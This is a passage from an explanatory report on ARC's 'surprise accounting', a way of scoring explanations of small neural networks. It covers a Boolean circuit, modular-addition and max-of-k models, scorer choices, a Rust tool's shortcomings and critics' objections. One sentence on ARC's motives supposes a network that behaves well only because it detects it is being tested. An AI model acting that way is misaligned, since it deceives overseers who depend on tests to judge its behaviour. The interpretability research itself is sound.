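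That would also resolve an oddity in the table above. An observer who had checked 320 neurons and found the same match in every one would strongly expect it in the other 192, but the rules forbid extrapolating from samples. Each match counts as a separate coincidence until somebody identifies a common cause, and training's pull on the phases looks like such a cause. The proof covers squaring neurons in a simplified version of early training, so it does not yet apply to this transformer, but an explanation that started from training could plausibly replace hundreds of checks with one argument.

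The tally also assumes that nothing else in the network interferes, which was false for some of the networks in Swaroop's experiments. These networks were trained on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong, and they got 0.4% of unseen pairs right. When Swaroop rebuilt them from their own frequencies and phases, using square waves for the input weights, they got 95.8% right. An observer who knew only those frequencies and phases would expect the original networks to do about as well, and would be wrong on nearly every pair. The assumption holds for the main network of Yip and colleagues, which makes no mistakes, but an observer couldn't learn that from the frequencies and phases alone.

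## How far do the totals depend on the scorer's choices?

The explanation of the modular-addition transformer takes about 5,050 bits if the scorer treats single-frequency neurons as normal, and about 148,000 if the scorer treats them as a coincidence. The network is the same, so the whole difference comes from that choice. Some choices change the totals for all of a network's explanations by similar amounts, so the best explanation stays the best. Others change which explanation is best, which matters more because the score is mainly used to compare explanations. The re-scored totals in this section are this report's own calculations.

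### Which circuits could it have been?

When a reader of the 2024 post asked why noticing an OR gate adds only 1 bit, Hilton replied that the figure rested on a "somewhat arbitrary" choice to consider only AND and OR gates. If the choice also included XOR, another common gate, which outputs TRUE when exactly one of its two inputs is TRUE, and all three types were equally likely, noticing an OR gate would add log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

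Stating that the final gate is an OR then adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A pair of partner gates has one AND and one OR with probability 2/9, so each pair checked adds 2.17 bits. XOR gates also weaken the link between the two halves of the circuit, because two XOR gates with opposite inputs give equal outputs. If partner signals have an average product of −r before a stage of gates, their average product after it is −(2r − r²)/9. Over three stages, the average product goes from −1 to −0.111, −0.023 and finally −0.005, whereas in ARC's class it ends at −0.125.

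| What the observer has noticed | Total with AND and OR | Total with XOR as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 107.25 | 107.8 |
| Final OR, and the NOT pattern | 107.17 | 122.2 |
| The same, plus all seven gate pairs | 23 | 31.8 |

In ARC's class, the NOT pattern saves slightly more than the 15 bits it takes to describe. With XOR gates added to the class, it saves only 0.6 bits, so the two middle rows swap ranks. The complete explanation's total rises by 9 bits but is still the lowest by a wide margin.

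For M(2,2), the 10-parameter network, choosing a different class changes the total but not ARC's comparison between the total and the bits of optimisation. ARC counts 11 bits for each near-equality by assuming that the ratio of the coefficients was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If ratios in the class followed a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each near-equality would add 8 bits, and the total would fall from 40 to 34. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1/16 to 16, each would add 12.5 bits, and the total would rise to 43. The bits of optimisation would move by the same amount, since any network this accurate needs both near-equalities.

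Hilton does not think a single reference class is enough. He wants to allow explanations that combine several, perhaps including "subjective" reference classes that match no exact probability distribution. In 2024 he described the core problem as unresolved.

An ARC researcher has since suggested borrowing from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A related quantity, *sophistication*, is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. For Hilton's circuit, that set could be the 2²² circuits that fit the complete explanation, because his looks like a random pick from them. With such a rule, a scorer could find the structure without relying on taste. But no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and the researcher calls ARC's thoughts on encoding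 structure "half-baked".

### Naming a part and swapping two parts

The same reader objected that an explanation must also specify which gate it is about. Identifying one of 15 gates takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. All three of ARC's explanations of the circuit mention the final gate, so adding these bits raises their totals equally, to 111.2, 111.1 and 26.9 bits, and leaves their ranking unchanged.

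Whether the scorer should add bits for naming the neuron depends on what the total is meant to measure. Suppose one neuron in 1,024 has a striking property, and a researcher finds it in neuron 7 of a sixteen-neuron network. The fact that neuron 7 has the property carries 10 bits of surprise. The fact that at least one of the sixteen has it carries only about 6 bits, because there were sixteen chances, and learning which one carries the other 4. The 10 bits therefore already include the 4 for naming the neuron. Adding 4 more makes sense only if the total measures the length of a written message, which has to contain the number 7.

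One could also argue for counting only the 6 bits, because hidden neurons can swap places without affecting the network's behaviour, which makes the number 7 just a label. For M(16,10), the 432-parameter network, the partial explanation describes five neurons. Their weights account for 255 bits. Naming the neurons raises this to 274, and treating the labels as meaningless lowers it to 236. All three versions are still worse than no explanation.

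In M(2,2), ARC counts 2 bits for the signs of the two input weights. If the order of the neurons is just a label, the signs need only differ, which takes 1 bit, and the total falls from 40 to 39. The 512 neurons of the modular-addition network can be ordered in far more ways, but ignoring their order doesn't lower the total, because the explanation makes the same claim about every neuron.

A symmetry that a network learned, unlike one guaranteed by its design, adds to the total because an observer has to find it in the weights. If the modular-addition network answers correctly, adding 1 to both inputs raises the answer by 2 (wrapping round at 59). A scorer who assumed this shift symmetry, along with the symmetry between the two inputs, would have only 30 separate answers to explain. They carry 176 bits, far fewer than any explanation of the neurons. But the network's design doesn't guarantee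 the shift symmetry, so the 176 bits leave out what it takes to find it.

### Are the outputs separate coin tosses?

For every total for "right on each of N inputs", the scorer treats the outputs as independent until an explanation links them. This assumption is odd for a network, since the same weights produce all its outputs. Most people who had seen a circuit output TRUE 200 times in a row would expect TRUE the next time.

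One way to model such a person is to assume they start out believing that every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. They would then give N successes in a row a probability of 1/(N + 1).

| Network | Inputs | No explanation, independent outputs | No explanation, learning from outputs | With an explanation, independent outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boolean circuit | 256 | 256 | 8.0 | 23 |
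| M(2,2) | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13.7 | 40.9 |
| Modular addition | 3,481 | 20,477 | 11.8 | 5,050 |

An observer who learns from outputs gets a lower total without an explanation than the other observer gets with one. The learning observer need not be confident that the outputs are linked. For the circuit, a prior chance of 1 in 32,000 is enough, because it adds just under 15 bits to the 8, which keeps the total slightly below the other observer's 23.

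The method therefore works only if the observer refuses to extrapolate. ARC defends this refusal by arguing that sampling shows that a reason exists without showing what it is. The 8-bit observer can predict that the circuit's next output will be TRUE but doesn't know why. Another motive is safety, since a network might behave well in every test because it has detected that it is being tested, and an observer who extrapolates would be fooled.

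An ARC researcher concedes that treating unexamined cases as unrelated can give a terrible estimate. ARC claims that if the cases are linked, somebody could state the link and the estimator could use it. In the Boolean circuit, the 23-bit explanation is one such link.

Another reader asked how the method could be useful in practice, since a scorer must already know the phenomenon and nobody can run a large network on every input. Hilton suggested establishing a weaker claim by sampling, finding its best explanation, and then working out what that explanation implies for other inputs. He expected the complete explanation of the circuit to remain the best one for the claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The complete explanation does have the lowest of the three totals for that claim, at 23 bits, compared with 95.4 for the final OR and 241 for no explanation. It also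 implies that the other 1% of outputs are TRUE.

### Length, information or computation

"Cost" can mean the length of an explanation, the information it adds to the observer's starting beliefs, or the computation needed to use it, according to a LessWrong post that tried to turn ARC's ideas into concrete methods.

For the Boolean circuit, measuring description length and measuring information gained give the same count. Recording whether two partner gates are the same or different takes one yes/no value, which is 1 bit. Learning that they are different doubles the probability of their actual settings from 1/4 to 1/2, which is also 1 bit.

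An explanation's length and the information it carries can differ widely when one rule covers many parts. "Every neuron's output phase is within 0.1 radians of twice its input phase" is a short sentence, but for the modular-addition network it carries 2,546 bits of information, because 512 random phases would almost never obey it. Scoring the explanation by length would give a much smaller number. But length depends on the language, which a scorer can easily abuse. The LessWrong post gives the example of a program with a single switch, where one setting gives the naive guess and the other gives the measured answer. Flipping the switch takes 1 bit and leaves nothing unexplained.

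An even simpler trick, which works on any trained network, is to retrain it from its random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). The ARC researcher points out that a short program and a seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. If an observer already has the training program, and it always gives the same result for the same seed, a 32-bit seed determines every weight. The observer can then run the retrained network on every input and have no surprise left, so the total is 32 bits, less than the 40 for M(2,2) and the 5,050 for modular addition.

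This explanation's computation counts against it, but its length and information do not. The researcher suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, from a short, slow one to longer, faster ones. ARC's squared-error standard deals with the problem more directly, because its time limit is too short to repeat the training unless the number of samples is huge.

Including computation in the score can also reverse a ranking. For the max-of-k transformer's answers to all 16.8 million sequences, a list of the rewritten weights scores 168,000 bits and the mechanism 246,000. But getting the answers from the weights requires running the network on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Adding 1 bit for every 1.8 billion operations would cancel the advantage of the weights, and adding any more would put the mechanism ahead. There is no agreed rate for converting operations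 to bits.

### Why not choose a simpler circuit?

Hilton told a reader that minimum description length selects a model for a set of data, while surprise accounting evaluates explanations of a given model.

In the Boolean circuit, the data might be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. Under minimum description length, the best circuit would then be one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to use gates, the best would be something like "x₁ OR NOT x₁". This takes 9 bits to specify, with 1 for the type of gate, 3 to identify each of its two inputs and 1 per input for whether it is negated. That is much less than 23 bits, but it is a different circuit, so it doesn't explain why Hilton's fifteen gates always output TRUE.

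Minimum description length and surprise accounting come closer if the data are the circuit's own settings. Hilton's circuit has 45 yes/no settings, so listing them takes 45 bits. A receiver who knows the complete explanation needs only 22 more bits to reconstruct the list. The explanation therefore saves 23 bits, exactly the number that surprise accounting adds for it. Minimum description length subtracts these bits because the regularity makes the circuit shorter to describe, while surprise accounting adds them because a random circuit would be unlikely to have that regularity, so something must have selected for it.

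### A tool that measures only agreement

*candle-mi*, an open-source interpretability library written in Rust, has a "surprise accounting" module for *AlgZoo* models. The user supplies a predictor of the network's answers. The tool runs the network and the predictor on random inputs and reports how accurate each one is and how often they agree. It does not report anything in bits or count the predictor's complexity.

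The built-in "oracle" predictor finds the second-largest number directly, without using the weights, so its rate of agreement with a network equals the network's accuracy. One of the tool's own tests uses a ten-parameter network whose hidden-state weights are all zero. This network retains nothing about the first number and answers from the sign of the second, which is right about 75% of the time (own calculation). The test uses the oracle as the predictor and passes if it beats chance. But the tool scores the oracle against itself, so it gets 100% whatever the network does.

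Without the missing charge, the tool would rate ARC's analysis of the wedges, an exact copy of the weights and the oracle as practically equal predictors for M(2,2). All three would agree with the network on at least 12,999 of 13,000 typical inputs. Under surprise accounting, the wedge analysis scores about 41 bits and the copy 320. The oracle scores the full 13,000 bits, like a table of outputs, because it only restates the phenomenon.

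The tool also draws its inputs uniformly between −3 and 3, while ARC uses a standard normal distribution. More of the tool's inputs lie close to the diagonal where M(2,2) makes its mistakes, so the expected error rate rises from 1 in 12,900 to about 1 in 8,200 (own calculation).

### Objections to heuristic arguments

Some critics doubt the whole approach. One, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, argued that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the network cannot include the history behind that text. A scorer could treat such facts as given, but it is unclear where to stop, and treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as given would defeat the purpose.

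In 2026, ARC answered that only data from an unknown source can contain brute facts. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. The objection therefore has little force against the small networks scored here, because their inputs come from a known list or formula. By the same reasoning, ARC can't excuse a failure on M(16,10) by calling that network's accuracy a brute fact.

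The former researcher also pointed out that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without creating a formal language for them. Without such a language, two scorers who disagree about whether a step adds to the total have no way to settle it, even for a small network. Hilton concedes that much of the scoring remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC objected that there is no preferred assumption of independence. Whether two parts of a circuit behave independently is a mathematical question whose answer depends on the circuit. The mathematician has withdrawn an earlier criticism that ARC was wrong to try to combine logic and statistics in one theory, since explaining surprising behaviour in circuits may well require both. The mathematician still doesn't expect anyone to be able to find structure hidden by cryptography. ARC accepts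 that somebody could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no analysis of the finished network would succeed, which is one reason it wants to watch networks during training. A total far above the bits of optimisation may therefore mean that a better explanation exists, but not necessarily one that anyone could find from the weights.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving facts out. Adding a true fact to a heuristic argument sometimes makes its estimate worse, so a scorer who picks the facts can push the estimate in either direction. When the phenomenon covers every input, as it does for the Boolean circuit, the scorer compares the prediction with the real outputs, so a skewed estimate shows up in the remaining surprise. The remaining surprise can't reveal errors on inputs that nobody has checked.

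*Returning to ARC* responds to the doubt that good explanations exist at all by citing the record of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computational experiment. People found most of the phenomena in that record by hand, unlike the weights of M(16,10), which gradient descent found. The director thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The ARC researcher expects simple models to be an important part of the evidence and writes that continued failure on them "will be a huge red flag".
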